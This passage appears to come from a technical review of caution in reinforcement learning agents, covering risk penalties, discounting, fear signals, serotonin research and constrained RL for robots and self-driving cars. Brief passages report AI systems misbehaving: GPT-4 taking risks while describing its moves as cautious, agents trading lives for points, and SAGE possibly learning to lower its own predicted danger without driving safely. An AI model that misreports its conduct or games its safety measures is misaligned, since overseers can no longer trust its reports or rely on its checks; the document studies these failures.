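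Han and colleagues conclude that the agents lack an instinct for self-preservation, and note that standard reinforcement learning has no notion of death. The rewards probably explain much of this. The penalty for getting caught was no larger than the reward for reaching the goal, and later rewards counted for less, so taking a quicker route with some extra risk was reasonable. The mice were not in danger of dying either, but evolution had prepared them for predators that kill.

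To make the agents more like mice, Han and colleagues first multiplied the penalties in remembered bad experiences by 200. The agents then followed walls more and varied their routes, but they still did not wait at the entrance. Adding a penalty for every surprising state did not make them wait either, and it seemed to cancel much of the benefit of the first change. One likely reason is that such a penalty also discourages surprising moves from danger to safety. Han and colleagues therefore dropped it, kept the first change, and altered the value that the agent learns to predict:

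target = r + γ [Q(s′, a′) − c × variance of Q(s′, a) across actions]

Here a′ is the action the policy would take in the next state, and c sets the strength of the penalty. With both changes, the agents waited on 32 per cent of runs, compared with 28 per cent for mice. They took 13.9 steps on average, compared with 14.0 for mice and 7.1 for the original agents. The places they visited overlapped with the mice's by 86 per cent, up from 21 per cent.

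These figures measure how closely the agent resembles mice, not how safe it is, and the overlap counts only whether both the agent and the mice had been to a place. The penalty measures how much the agent's value estimates differ between actions, rather than how little it knows, although Han and colleagues call it uncertainty. If an agent knows for certain that one action is worth 1 and another −1, the variance is 1. If it knows nothing about either and guesses 0.5 for both, the variance is 0. The penalty therefore steers the agent away from places where a wrong move is much worse than a right one, which is a sensible kind of caution near a known predator. The penalty can vanish in a place the agent has never seen, because its guesses there may all be alike.

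The penalty had to be set carefully because a high one could make the agent too timid and a low one left it reckless. Most of the added caution came from what the designers chose to penalise and how heavily. The agents then learned where to be cautious from being caught. General knowledge of the world did not seem to be enough to produce caution. GPT-4, a language model from 2023, took similar risks in a smaller number of trials, even while describing its movements as cautious.

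### When to explore and when to hold back

Uncertainty should affect exploration differently in the slot machine and novel object examples, mainly because their worst outcomes differ. The building example can show how much this matters. As before, the signposted route earns 1 per trip and the unmarked route earns 2 or nothing with equal probability, but now the unmarked route in some buildings contains a fatal staircase. The table gives the highest share of buildings with a fatal staircase at which trying the unmarked route once is still worthwhile on average.

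| Cost of a fall | 10 trips left | 100 trips left |
|---|---|---|
| The robot's remaining earnings | 31% | 33% |
| Remaining earnings plus 1,000 in damage | 0.4% | 4.3% |

If a fall only ends the robot's own future trips, the number of trips remaining barely changes the acceptable risk, because more trips raise both what the robot can gain from a shortcut and what it can lose in a fall. If a fall also injures someone, the acceptable risk is far lower and depends on how many trips remain to make up for the possible damage. A robot trained only on its own earnings will accept the risk in the first row, whatever its owner would prefer.

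Both rows assume that the robot knows how common the staircases are, but in an unfamiliar place it may not know this, and it cannot find out by falling. Lloyd and Dayan make the same point about animals, which can rarely explore to find the best response to a mortal threat. Animals have instead evolved ready-made defences such as fleeing. An agent's equivalent is whatever its designers build in or it learns in earlier training. Theorists have proved limits on what any agent can learn on its own where traps exist.

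An agent that responds to doubt by repeating familiar actions assumes that they are still safe, which is risky when the world has changed. On a newly wet floor, the robot's usual speed is dangerous, so Yu and Dayan's advice to rely less on old knowledge is sound. But the robot should not replace its usual action with a random one.

An uncertain agent can often do better by gathering information in a way that exposes it to little harm. The robot, for example, can test its brakes at low speed in the middle of the corridor, well before it reaches the stairs. The mice did something similar when they approached with their tails behind them or paused at the entrance to the arena, as did the rats when they waited for more flashes. Shen and Dayan note that cautious animals could also learn by watching bolder ones. Slot machine tests cannot show whether an agent would look first if it could, because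 the only way to learn about an arm is to pull it.

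## Does giving more weight to the future make an agent safer?

Dangerous choices often bring reward first and harm later. The discount factor γ, which Doya's mapping pairs with serotonin, determines how much the later harm counts. Suppose the delivery robot gets a reward of 5 now for skipping a brake check, but will then have an accident 20 steps later, with a reward of −100.

| Discount factor (γ) | Present weight of the accident | Choice |
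|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 82 | Check the brakes |
| 0.9 | 12 | Check the brakes |
| 0.8 | 1 | Skip the check |

The robot's choice switches at a γ of about 0.86. It predicts the same accident in all three rows, but at γ = 0.8 it gives the accident almost no weight. A larger penalty could make up for this, but the penalty would have to grow as γ falls.

### When a longer view justifies more risk

Giving more weight to the future can make an agent take more risks when the danger comes before the benefit. Suppose the robot has to cross a wet landing at the top of the stairs to reach a floor with more deliveries. If it gets across, it earns 1 per step from then on, worth 1/(1 − γ) in total. If it falls, it loses 100 at once and earns nothing more. Staying put earns nothing. The robot should cross if the chance of a fall is below 4.8 per cent at γ = 0.8, 9.1 per cent at γ = 0.9 and 50 per cent at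 γ = 0.99, the same setting that made it check its brakes.

A far-sighted estimate is also harder to learn because it includes the noise in every reward along the way. If each step's reward has a standard deviation of 1, the discounted total of a single run has a standard deviation of 1/√(1 − γ²), which is 2.3 at γ = 0.9 and 7.1 at γ = 0.99. To estimate the average total with a standard error of 0.5, the robot needs about 21 runs at γ = 0.9 and about 200 at γ = 0.99.

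The best γ can therefore differ between two choices in the same task (Masset, Tano and colleagues, *Multi-timescale reinforcement learning in the brain*, 2025). A preprint of the paper describes a simulated maze with two junctions. Most places in the maze gave a random reward between −0.5 and 0.5, but two gave exactly 1, and the agent had little experience to learn from. At the first junction, short-sighted agents chose almost at random because the sure rewards were too far away to affect their estimates. At the second, far-sighted agents did worse because noise from beyond the nearby reward obscured it. An agent that learned with one discount factor chose correctly at most 83 per cent of the time, and one that learned with two did so 94 per cent of the time.

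### Discounting as a chance of survival

Even an agent that cares equally about all times has a reason to discount, since it may not last long enough to collect a later reward. If it has a chance h of being destroyed or shut down at each step, called the hazard, then a reward one step later counts for

γ(1 − h)

With γ = 0.99 and a hazard of 10 per cent per step, the product is 0.99 × 0.9 = 0.891, so the accident 20 steps ahead weighs 9.9 instead of 82. At a hazard of 20 per cent, it weighs 0.9, and the robot skips the brake check.

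Discounting future harm by a robot's chance of survival is reasonable if the robot cannot affect the hazard and the harm disappears along with the robot. But a robot that leaks oil on the stairs may be out of service by the time somebody slips. Its chance of survival is then no reason for its owner to discount the injury.

In most dangerous places, the hazard also depends on what the agent does. Let V be the value of the agent's future if it survives the next step. A riskier action is worth taking only if

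extra reward now > γ × extra hazard × V

Suppose hurrying past the stairs earns an extra reward of 2 but raises the hazard on that step from 1 to 20 per cent. If the robot survives, it earns 1 per step from the next step on. At γ = 0.95, its future is worth 20, so the expected loss from hurrying is 0.95 × 0.19 × 20 = 3.6, and the robot goes slowly. At γ = 0.9, its future is worth 10, the expected loss falls to 1.7, and the robot hurries.

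A "fear" signal that lowered γ from 0.95 to 0.9 near stairs would therefore make the robot less careful there, because lowering γ for every action reduces V, which is what the robot stands to lose. To make the robot careful, h has to represent the danger of each action separately.

The same signal might still keep the robot away from stairs. If the signal was active during training, the robot will have learned that positions near stairs have less valuable futures, and it will tend to avoid them. The signal is harmful when the robot has to go near stairs anyway.

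Uncertainty about the hazard is a reason to look further ahead. Suppose the robot thinks the hazard in a building is equally likely to be 1 or 20 per cent per step. Its chance of lasting 20 steps is then the average of 0.99²⁰ and 0.8²⁰, or about 41 per cent. If it instead used the average hazard of 10.5 per cent at every step, it would calculate a chance of 11 per cent and give a loss 20 steps away about a quarter of its proper weight. That estimate is too low because the longer the robot lasts, the more likely it is that the building is one of the safer ones. No single γ can reproduce the correct weights, which fall quickly at first and then more slowly. People and animals usually discount in roughly this way, and Masset and colleagues note that doing so can be the best response to an uncertain environment.

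### Gambling near ruin

An agent close to running out of money, battery or a user's patience has little left to lose. Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, work out how this changes its choices. In their model, the agent has a budget b that rises and falls with its rewards, and it has to stop when the budget reaches zero. Its loss on any step can't exceed what it has left, so a reward R counts as

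the larger of R and −b

In one of the paper's examples, an AI assistant's budget is the user's goodwill. The assistant has 10 units left and one more answer to give.

| Answer | Possible outcomes | True average | Average with losses capped at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for more detail | +1 always | 1 | 1 |
| Moderate | +10 (90%) or −20 (10%) | 7 | 8 |
| Very detailed | +10 (95%) or −100 (5%) | 4.5 | 9 |

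The moderate answer would serve the user best, but the assistant ignores 90 of the 100 units of possible loss and so prefers the very detailed one. Jarne Ornia and colleagues call this limited liability. They compare it to an AI system that invests for a company. If the company goes bankrupt, the system only stops collecting rewards, while people may still owe the debts.

The agent's attitude to risk depends on both its budget and its horizon. With a small budget and a long horizon, it plays safe, because it would lose all later rewards if it were ruined. With a small budget and a short horizon, it gambles. With a large budget, it picks the action with the highest average reward. In these calculations, an agent with a small budget stops choosing the risky action only once its horizon reaches a threshold between 100 and 200 steps, which corresponds to a γ of 0.99 or more by OIST's rule of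 thumb. A signal that lowered γ as the battery ran down would therefore push an agent towards gambling.

Jarne Ornia and colleagues also argue that penalties alone will not stop the gambling. Increasing the penalty from −100 to −1,000 changes nothing, because the assistant still counts only 10 of it. They propose rewarding a safe alternative, which works only if some available action cannot lead to the bad outcome. In this example, the reward for asking for more detail would have to be above 9.

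This conclusion depends on the cap. An engineer training an agent in a simulator can give it the full −100 on its last step, whatever its budget, and then the moderate answer is again the best one. The result applies when the training setup, or the agent's own planning, stops counting losses at zero, as in a simulator where a crash only ends the episode.

The researchers also gave a gambling problem to five language models from early 2025 or before. Players started with $1 and, each round, could take a sure $1 or make a bet with equal chances of winning or losing $10. Over three rounds, the expected final budget is $6.88 after betting first and $6.50 after taking the sure dollar first. The three models trained to reason step by step bet when they could think for as long as they wanted, but took the sure dollar when told to think briefly. The other two models took the sure dollar, and all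 five did so when the game lasted ten rounds. Jarne Ornia and colleagues present this as an illustration rather than a statistical result, but it suggests that better planning can make an agent more willing to gamble if its objective rewards gambling.

### Losing the future only for breaking a rule

The survival formula can also help to enforce safety limits if the extra discounting depends on what the agent does wrong. Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024), in *CaT* (short for "Constraints as Terminations"), trained a four-legged robot this way. They multiply the value of its future by

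γ(1 − δ)

where δ is zero as long as the robot respects every limit. When it breaks one, δ rises with the size of the violation:

δ = maximum penalty × (size of violation / largest recent violation)

The fraction cannot exceed 1. If the robot breaks several limits at once, only the highest δ counts. Suppose the robot exceeds its torque limit of 3 newton-metres by 0.4, the largest recent excess was 1, and the maximum penalty is 0.25. Then δ is 0.1, and the robot loses a tenth of the reward for that step and for every later one. In the earlier notation, this is a hazard of 10 per cent, but the robot can avoid it by staying within the limit.

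In simulation on flat ground, the trained robot exceeded the torque limit 0.5 per cent of the time. A robot trained with a more complicated constrained method exceeded it 8 per cent of the time and earned less reward. Both figures are averages over four training runs. Two stricter versions, one of which removed all future reward after any violation, learned nothing. Chane-Sane and colleagues suggest that an untrained robot always breaks some limit, so under these versions it never received any reward to learn from. Their method applies full-strength penalties to only a few limits, such as those on collisions, and raises the maximum penalty for the others from 0.05 to 0.25 during training.

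The real robot then crossed stairs, a slope and a platform about as high as itself. It succeeded in 79 per cent of attempts and exceeded the torque limit 0.5 per cent of the time. Another version treated the task as a constraint, so that failing to keep up the commanded speed also reduced the robot's future reward. This version succeeded in 91 per cent of attempts but exceeded the torque limit 1.7 per cent of the time. The first version often would not climb the stairs sideways, when it could see less of the ground ahead.

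The method assumes that the robot's expected future reward is positive. If the robot expects a loss of 100, a violation that removes half of its future reward cuts that loss to 50, so it has a reason to break the rule. Chane-Sane and colleagues therefore assume that rewards are never negative. *SoloParkour* (2024), which uses the same method, adds a bonus of 0.5 for every step the robot survives and raises any negative total to zero. The penalty is also weak near the end of a task, when little future reward remains to remove. Engineers also wrote more than 60 limits for this robot, each against a danger they had already thought of.

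### Does serotonin make animals value the future more?

If serotonin sets γ, stimulating serotonin neurons should make animals more willing to wait for any delayed reward. Miyazaki, Miyazaki and colleagues, including Doya, tested this in *Reward probability and timing uncertainty alter the effect of dorsal raphe serotonin* (2018). Mice held their noses in a port for three seconds to get a food pellet. On some trials no food came, and the researchers measured how long the mice waited before giving up.

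| Chance of food | Average wait without stimulation | Average wait with stimulation |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 6.95 s | 7.89 s |
| 50% | 6.04 s | 6.19 s |
| 25% | 5.69 s | 5.67 s |

Stimulation clearly lengthened the wait only when the chance of food was 75 per cent, though the 50 per cent condition had just three mice, too few to rule out a small effect. Stimulation had no effect on the wait for three pellets at a 25 per cent chance, even though they provide as much food on average as one pellet at 75 per cent. A higher γ should have made that delayed food more valuable too.

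Stimulation had a stronger effect when the timing of food was uncertain. With a 75 per cent chance of food, it lengthened the wait by 12 per cent when any food came after six seconds, and by 34 per cent when it came after two, six or ten. Miyazaki and colleagues conclude that serotonin raises a mouse's confidence that food is coming. Suppose a mouse starts out 75 per cent sure of food and has waited so long that only one delivery in ten would come later. By Bayes' rule, the chance that food is still on its way is 0.075 / (0.075 + 0.25), or 23 per cent. If stimulation raised the mouse's initial confidence to 90 per cent, it would put that chance at 47 per cent and keep waiting.

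An engineer who copied this signal could get an overconfident agent instead of a far-sighted one, because all the extra waiting shown in the table was for food that never came.

Serotonin also makes mice persist at an active task. *Activation of serotonin neurons promotes active persistence in a probabilistic foraging task* (Lottem, Banerjee and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment in which mice poked their noses into a port that was less likely to give water after each poke. The mice could then run to a fresh port at the other end of the box. Stimulating serotonin neurons raised the average number of pokes per visit from 13.6 to 14.7 in ten mice. This counts against the older idea that serotonin simply holds back action. It is also poor evidence for a higher γ, because the patient choice in this task is arguably to leave, since the run takes about three seconds and leads to better odds.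 Without stimulation, the mice left at close to the best moment, so the extra pokes probably meant they got less water.

Doya's account has changed since the original mapping. *Serotonergic modulation of cognitive computations* (Doya, Miyazaki and Miyazaki, 2021) proposes that serotonin signals how much time and how many resources are available. Plenty of time would favour safe choices, exploration and a high γ, while little time would favour gambling, faster learning and a low γ. The low-time pattern resembles the behaviour of Jarne Ornia and colleagues' agent near ruin, so an agent that copied all of these responses might take its biggest risks when its battery was low.

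The theory is a conjecture, and Doya and colleagues acknowledge that many observations do not fit it. They also review evidence that serotonin has different effects in different parts of the brain. Stimulating serotonin fibres in the orbitofrontal cortex, behind the eyes, lengthened waiting almost as much as stimulating the serotonin cells themselves. Stimulating fibres in the nucleus accumbens, a reward area deeper in the brain, did not affect waiting, although in another task it made animals choose larger, later rewards more often.

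Human drug studies provide better support for a link between serotonin and γ. *Dopamine and serotonin differentially associated with reward and punishment processes in humans* (Mkrtchian, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) combined 68 placebo-controlled studies of dopamine and 39 of serotonin in healthy volunteers. Raising serotonin reduced the discounting of rewards by 0.35 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.02 to 0.67), while the reduction for dopamine was only 0.08. All the serotonin studies of discounting offered a choice between smaller, sooner rewards and larger, later ones, which is close to what γ describes.

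But the interval for serotonin nearly includes zero, and many of the studies had a high risk of bias in how they assigned people to drug or placebo. The analysis also assumes drugs that lower serotonin have the opposite effect of drugs that raise it.

Mkrtchian and colleagues found other effects that may matter as much for caution. Serotonin improved learning from punishment or increased sensitivity to it (by 0.32 standard deviations). In six studies that tested the same people on drug and placebo, it also strengthened people's tendency to hold back when they might be punished (by 0.36). If these effects are real, serotonin could make people more careful without changing how they value the future.

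### Neurons with different discount factors

Doya's mapping assumes a single γ, but two papers published together in *Nature* in 2025 suggest that the brain uses many at once.

Masset and colleagues recorded dopamine neurons in mice that had learned which odours predicted water after 0.6, 1.5, 3.75 or 9.4 seconds. Each neuron's response shrank at its own rate as the delay grew. Across 50 neurons, the average discount factor was 0.56 per second, with a standard deviation of 0.21. Water 3.75 seconds away would keep about 2 per cent of its immediate value at a discount factor one standard deviation below the average, and 38 per cent at one standard deviation above. The researchers also recorded 43 of these neurons while the mice moved along a virtual corridor towards a reward. Neurons with a high discount factor in one task tended to have a high one in the other (r = 0.45), so the rate seems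 to be partly a fixed property of the cell.

Sousa, Bujalski and colleagues (2025) found similar variety in *A multidimensional distributional map of future reward in dopamine neurons*. They could estimate the likely size and timing of a reward from less than half a second of the neurons' activity. According to *Many Possible Futures* (2025), an account from the Champalimaud Foundation, where most of the team works, the neurons gave more weight to distant rewards when rewards usually came late, but their ranking relative to one another stayed the same. *Dopamine transients follow a striatal gradient of reward time horizons* reports that dopamine signals in different parts of the rat striatum also cover different spans of future time.

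An agent with several discount factors can recover information that it would lose with only one. At γ = 0.9, a loss of 100 after 20 steps and a loss of 13.5 on the next step both weigh about 12, so the robot cannot tell them apart. At γ = 0.99, they weigh 82 and 13. The robot can also work out when a loss will happen from the ratio between its two weights, because each step multiplies that ratio by 0.99/0.9 = 1.1. For the larger loss, the ratio is 6.7, or 1.1²⁰, so the loss is 20 steps away. With several losses at different times, the robot would need more than two discount factors.

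In such a system, a metalearning signal could adjust how much each estimate contributes to a decision without changing a global γ. Masset and colleagues see their results as support for this kind of design, but they do not yet know how the brain would combine the estimates or whether serotonin is involved. The neurons' discount factors also did not correlate with how fast the mice licked while they waited for water, the study's measure of discounting in behaviour.

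For safety, an engineer could use separate discount factors for harm and reward. If the robot discounts harm at 0.99 and reward at 0.9, it checks its brakes, because it weighs the accident at 82 against a gain of 5. It also refuses to cross the wet landing if the chance of a fall exceeds 9.1 per cent. A single γ makes it this careful in both cases only if it lies between about 0.86 and 0.9. With separate factors, a signal could shorten the robot's horizon for rewards without reducing the weight it gives to future harm. The mice in both *Nature* papers worked for water and faced no serious losses, so the recordings do not show that brains separate harm from reward in this way. The robot would also have to learn its estimate of harm at γ = 0.99, where learning takes the most experience.

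## Do learned fear signals prevent disasters better than constrained reinforcement learning?

An agent that estimates harm separately from reward needs experience from which to learn about harm, and a rule for how much harm should count against reward. Some researchers give the agent a learned signal called fear, which rises when a disaster seems close. Others use constrained reinforcement learning, in which the agent maximises reward while keeping a separate measure of harm, such as collisions per trip, under a limit. The two approaches overlap because the most developed fear signals are used within constrained reinforcement learning.

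### Fearing the steps before a disaster

*Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2018) addresses a kind of forgetting in deep Q-networks, neural networks that learn to estimate action values from a store of past experience. Once a network has learned to avoid a disaster, disasters become rare in that store. As the network keeps training on other experience, its estimates for the dangerous states drift, and eventually it makes the same mistake again. A larger penalty does not help, because the network forgets the penalty too.

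Their remedy is a second network, the fear model, which estimates the probability that a state will lead to disaster within a set number of steps, the fear radius. When a disaster happens, the agent puts the states just before it, up to the fear radius, into a "danger" store. It puts the earlier states of that episode into a "safe" store. The fear model trains on equal numbers of examples from each. Disasters are rare enough for the agent to keep every danger state, so the fear model does not forget them. Its output F then lowers the value that Q-learning aims for:

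target = r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − λ F(s′)

The engineer chooses λ, the fear factor. In the first junction example, the outcome of the delivery robot's right turn was worth 4.6. If the right-hand corridor passes a staircase and F is 0.3 there, a λ of 10 reduces that value to 1.6, and the robot has a reason to prefer the left turn, which has an estimated value of 3.

Lipton and colleagues tested the method on a toy game in which a player earns more the higher it stands on a hill but falls off if it goes past the top. The ordinary network learned to play well, then started always moving uphill, and kept falling periodically for as long as it trained. With a fear radius of 5 and a λ of 40, every agent stopped falling within 14 runs. Replaying remembered disasters more often, without a fear model, did no better than the ordinary network. The benefit seems to come from marking the approach to a disaster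 as dangerous, not just from remembering the disaster.

The fear radius has to be long enough for the agent to react. In a second game, the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. In the runs that went badly with a short radius, the fear model gave a warning only in the last five moves, when the pole was already certain to fall. In the good runs, it often gave intermediate values between 0.1 and 0.5, which probably gave the agent more information about which direction was safer. Lipton and colleagues lengthened the radius to 20 for this game.

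Lipton and colleagues counted every lost life as a disaster on three Atari games. The fearful agents earned more reward on all three. On Asteroids they also lost fewer lives, but on Seaquest they lost about as many as before. The researchers suggest that the Seaquest agents may have learned to trade lives for points. A fixed λ permits this because enough reward can outweigh the penalty for danger.

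They also proved a limit on how much reward an agent can lose because of the fear penalty. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the best policy spends at most a fraction ε of its time in danger states, an agent that learns the best policy under the penalty loses at most λε in average reward per step. This is because the penalty would reduce the original best policy's score by at most λε. The best policy under the penalty must score at least as well as that reduced score, and removing the penalty can only raise its score.

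With λ = 0.5, as in the Atari games, and ε = 0.02, the loss is at most 0.01. With λ = 40, as in the hill game, and the same ε, the limit is 0.8 out of a possible 1, which is a very weak guarantee. The guarantee is also weak for a robot whose best route runs along the top of a staircase, because ε is then large. The theorem limits lost reward but does not limit disasters. A second theorem shows that the effect of errors in the fear model shrinks as the number of training examples grows, but its proof contains a factor of 3,200. For a classifier with a VC dimension (a measure of flexibility) of 1,000 and λ = 1, it guarantees nothing until the model has been trained on more than three million examples.

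### Fear from a few examples

Lipton and colleagues' agent has to experience disasters before it can learn to fear them. Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*, tried to avoid this by showing the agent what danger looks like. In their simulated street, the agent has to walk along a pavement to a goal. Stepping into the road ends the episode without any penalty, so ordinary training gives the agent no signal that anything bad has happened.

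The researchers collected 38 three-step image sequences that approach the road and 38 that do not. A network with a memory compares the agent's latest three views with these examples and estimates the probability that they match the dangerous ones. If the probability exceeds a threshold, the agent receives a negative reward, so lowering the threshold makes this fear signal easier to trigger.

| Agent | Average episode length (maximum 150 steps) | Average task reward |
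|---|---|---|
| No fear signal | 115 | 0 |
| Fear of single images | 61 | 0.000 |
| Fear of sequences, threshold 0.25 | 129 | 0.001 |
| Fear of sequences, threshold 0.60 | 135 | 0.000 |
| Fear of sequences, threshold 0.95 | 108 | 0.001 |

The results only weakly support Sanchez and colleagues' conclusion that a low threshold produces an agent that "freezes up" and a high one produces a risk-taker. The agent with the middle threshold survived longest, and the differences between thresholds are not much larger than the variation between runs. Every agent also received almost no reward, whereas an earlier method that started from a known good policy averaged 0.769. Episode length is a poor measure of safety here, because an agent that stood still for all 150 steps would get a perfect score.

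The most instructive result is the failure in the second row, where an older design compared single images and its fear signal never dropped to zero. The penalties came to about 0.5 per step, so an agent that survived all 150 steps would have lost about 73 points, while walking into the road ended the penalties at once. The agent lasted about half as long as the one without a fear signal. Constant fear penalties can thus give an agent a reason to seek the disaster they were meant to prevent.

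### A price for harm that adjusts itself

In both designs, the engineer has to guess how strong fear should be. In constrained reinforcement learning, the engineer decides how much harm is acceptable, and the training process works out the strength. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, write the problem as:

maximise J_R subject to J_C ≤ d

J_R is the expected total reward per episode, J_C is the expected total cost, and d is the budget. PPO-Lagrangian, a standard method, trains the policy to maximise reward minus λ times cost. After each batch of episodes, it changes λ by a rule that in outline is:

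λ ← max(0, λ + η (J_C − d))

λ is the Lagrange multiplier, the penalty on the agent per unit of cost, and η sets how fast λ changes. Suppose the budget is 25, η is 0.01 and λ starts at 0.5. If a batch of episodes averages a cost of 40, λ rises to 0.65. If the next batch averages 35, λ rises to 0.75, and if the one after that averages 20, λ drops to 0.70.

The multiplier is therefore already an adaptive signal that rises after harm and falls when things go well. It fits the definition of an affect-like signal as well as most quantities that researchers call fear do. Unlike Lipton and colleagues' fixed λ, it keeps rising while the agent exceeds its budget, so the agent cannot keep causing disasters to gain points indefinitely.

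The multiplier λ can be unstable, however. Suppose a shortcut earns the delivery robot 2 per trip but causes a near miss on half of its trips, while the signposted route earns 1 and causes none. The engineer allows 0.2 near misses per trip. The best policy within this budget takes the shortcut on 40 per cent of trips and earns 1.4 on average. But after the penalty, the shortcut is worth more than the signposted route when λ is below 2 and less when λ is above 2. If the robot responds fully to each change, it takes the shortcut every time until λ passes 2, then avoids it until λ falls below 2 again. Its average may be acceptable, but for long stretches it has near misses at 2.5 times the permitted rate.

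Engineers can reduce these swings with feedback control, the technique behind thermostats and cruise control. The ordinary rule adds up past overspending. A method called PID-Lagrangian also takes account of the present excess and of how fast the cost is changing:

λ = max(0, K₁ × present excess + K₂ × sum of past excesses + K₃ × change in cost)

The first term raises the penalty as soon as cost exceeds the limit and removes that increase as soon as the excess is gone. The third reacts while cost is still rising. The engineer now has to choose three numbers instead of one.

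An outer loop could learn those numbers, much as Xu and colleagues' meta-gradients learn γ, if its objective included both the cost and the reward.

All these multipliers respond to costs that the agent has already incurred, which *Seeing Before Colliding* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) argues is too late at racing speeds, where a collision takes an instant. But PPO-Lagrangian also trains a cost critic, a network that predicts future cost from each state, much as a fear model does. With γ = 0.99, a certain collision with a cost of 1 counts for 0.95 when it is five steps away and 0.61 when it is fifty steps away. Lipton and colleagues' fear model with a radius of 5 would be trained to output 1 and 0. The cost critic therefore gives earlier warning, but it can forget old disasters, whereas the fear model keeps its store of dangerous states.

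A budget on average cost also protects poorly against rare disasters. Suppose the budget is 25. If 24 out of 25 episodes have zero cost and the other has a cost of 625, the average is 25, so the Lagrange multiplier that penalizes cost does not rise. The bad episode would violate the same limit if it applied to the conditional value at risk, which is the average cost over the worst fraction of episodes.

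### Fear inside a constraint

Later designs combine the two ideas by using fear as the quantity to constrain. *Fear-Neuro-Inspired Reinforcement Learning for Safe Autonomous Driving* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced FNI-RL, which is modelled on the amygdala and, according to its code page, adds "an adversarial imagination mechanism" to constrained reinforcement learning. *Brain-SAD* (Rong, Yin and colleagues, 2026) explains that one agent learns to drive with a bound on its accumulated fear, while an adversary learns to make that fear as large as possible. The driver therefore practises in imagined traffic that is worse than usual.

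He and colleagues report that FNI-RL beat their baseline agents and drove about as well as 30 certified human drivers in dangerous situations. The team's university, NTU in Singapore, says FNI-RL was better than the human drivers at avoiding cars that suddenly cut in (NTU, 2024).

Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving*, go further with SAGE, which can also ask for help. SAGE has a world model, an ensemble of networks that predict the next state and the chance of a safety violation. It calculates fear as

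F = w × predicted chance of a violation + (1 − w) × predicted uncertainty

where w is between 0 and 1. It also calculates curiosity, the distance between the state it predicted and the state it then observed. Higher curiosity lowers the amount of fear that SAGE tolerates:

threshold = τ_max − ρ × (τ_max − τ_min)

Here ρ rises with curiosity. When fear exceeds the threshold, an expert briefly takes control. The expert may be a person, a set of rules or another trained policy.

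Suppose w is 0.5, the predicted chance of a violation is 0.2 and the uncertainty is 0.6, so fear is 0.4. Suppose also that the threshold can range from 0.2 to 0.6. On a familiar street with ρ = 0.1, the threshold is 0.56, which is above the fear value, so SAGE keeps driving. On an unfamiliar street with ρ = 0.9, the threshold drops to 0.24 and the expert takes over.

SAGE later imitates the expert's actions, giving more weight to those it estimates were better than its own. It also has a Lagrange multiplier that rises when average fear exceeds a target. PPO-Lagrangian uses nearly the same rule, but with recorded cost instead of predicted danger. Using predictions lets SAGE react before a collision, but only if they are right. Because the limit applies to the agent's own predictions, the agent may also learn to keep predicted danger low without driving safely.

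The signals also have weaknesses. Hu and colleagues use the uncertainty term as a proxy for epistemic uncertainty, but they calculate it by averaging the spread each network predicts rather than measuring how much the networks disagree. If five networks each predicted a pedestrian's position to within 10 cm but placed the pedestrian in five different lanes, the term would be low. Curiosity reacts late because SAGE can compare a prediction with the outcome only after it has moved. And since ρ depends on a running average of recent curiosity, large errors could become the baseline in a place that stays unfamiliar, and the threshold would rise again too soon.

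The argument that SAGE always assigns a crash a lower value than a safe drive also has a gap. When a violation occurs, SAGE assigns the action a large negative value. With rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.99, λ = 1 and a crash that becomes unavoidable within ten steps, Hu and colleagues' formula sets this value at −11.7. But their derivation subtracts the fear penalty once per drive, while the agent's value estimates subtract it at every step. A penalty of only 0.2 per step would add up to about 20, so a crash could get a higher value than a long, safe drive through traffic that triggers the fear signal. Sanchez and colleagues' single-image agent had this problem. Rewards for progress may well prevent it in SAGE in practice, but the formula does not guarantee that.

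### Did fear or the expert make SAGE safer?

SAGE's main driving test used 500 scenes recorded by Waymo, a self-driving car company, with 400 for training and 100 for testing. Hu and colleagues also made an adversarial version of the scenes, in which other cars behaved more dangerously, for example by cutting in. SAC and TD3 are standard reinforcement learning algorithms. The results for the test scenes, averaged over five training runs, were:

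| Method | Collisions, normal scenes | Collisions, adversarial scenes | Success, adversarial scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 | 20.6% | 46.6% | 44.0% |
| SAC | 21.2% | 43.8% | 46.8% |
| FNI-RL | 12.4% | 29.0% | 63.8% |
| SAGE | 8.8% | 13.2% | 79.6% |

SAGE achieved its large reduction in collisions while driving only slightly slower than SAC, averaging 7.9 metres per second in the adversarial scenes compared with 8.4. But the methods differed in much more than whether they used a fear signal.

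Only SAGE had an expert, a separately trained driving policy. The reward also gave SAC and TD3 little incentive to avoid collisions. It subtracted 1 for a collision and 10 for leaving the road, and it increased with forward progress. Apart from any progress that a crash prevented, hitting another car lowered the reward only as much as losing one unit of distance. SAGE also received a separate safety cost and the large negative value for violations. A standard constrained learner could have used the same safety cost, but Hu and colleagues did not test one. They also did not report an ablation, an experiment that removes one component at a time, so we cannot tell from the table how much fear, curiosity, imitation or the crash value contributed.

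The expert had an even larger advantage in another test. The agents drove one long route for 1,000 episodes and then switched to a second, with unfamiliar roads and vehicles such as fire engines. SAGE's performance dropped less than that of SAC or FNI-RL, and it recovered faster. But SAGE could call on an expert policy that had already trained on the second route, which was new to the other agents.

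Hu and colleagues' tests with a small wheeled robot provide better evidence because two of the comparison methods also learned from human guidance. The robot attempted each of four obstacle courses 20 times.

| Method | Guidance from an expert | Successful attempts out of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| SAC | No | 47 |
| Multi-Hug RL | Yes | 67 |
| HG-DAgger | Yes | 70 |
| SAGE | Yes | 80 |

HG-DAgger, which learns by imitating an expert's corrections, improves on SAC by more than twice as much as SAGE improves on HG-DAgger. Much of SAGE's advantage over ordinary training could therefore come from having a teacher. SAGE's ten additional successes over HG-DAgger may come from better-timed requests for help, but SAGE also combines imitation with reinforcement learning, which HG-DAgger does not.

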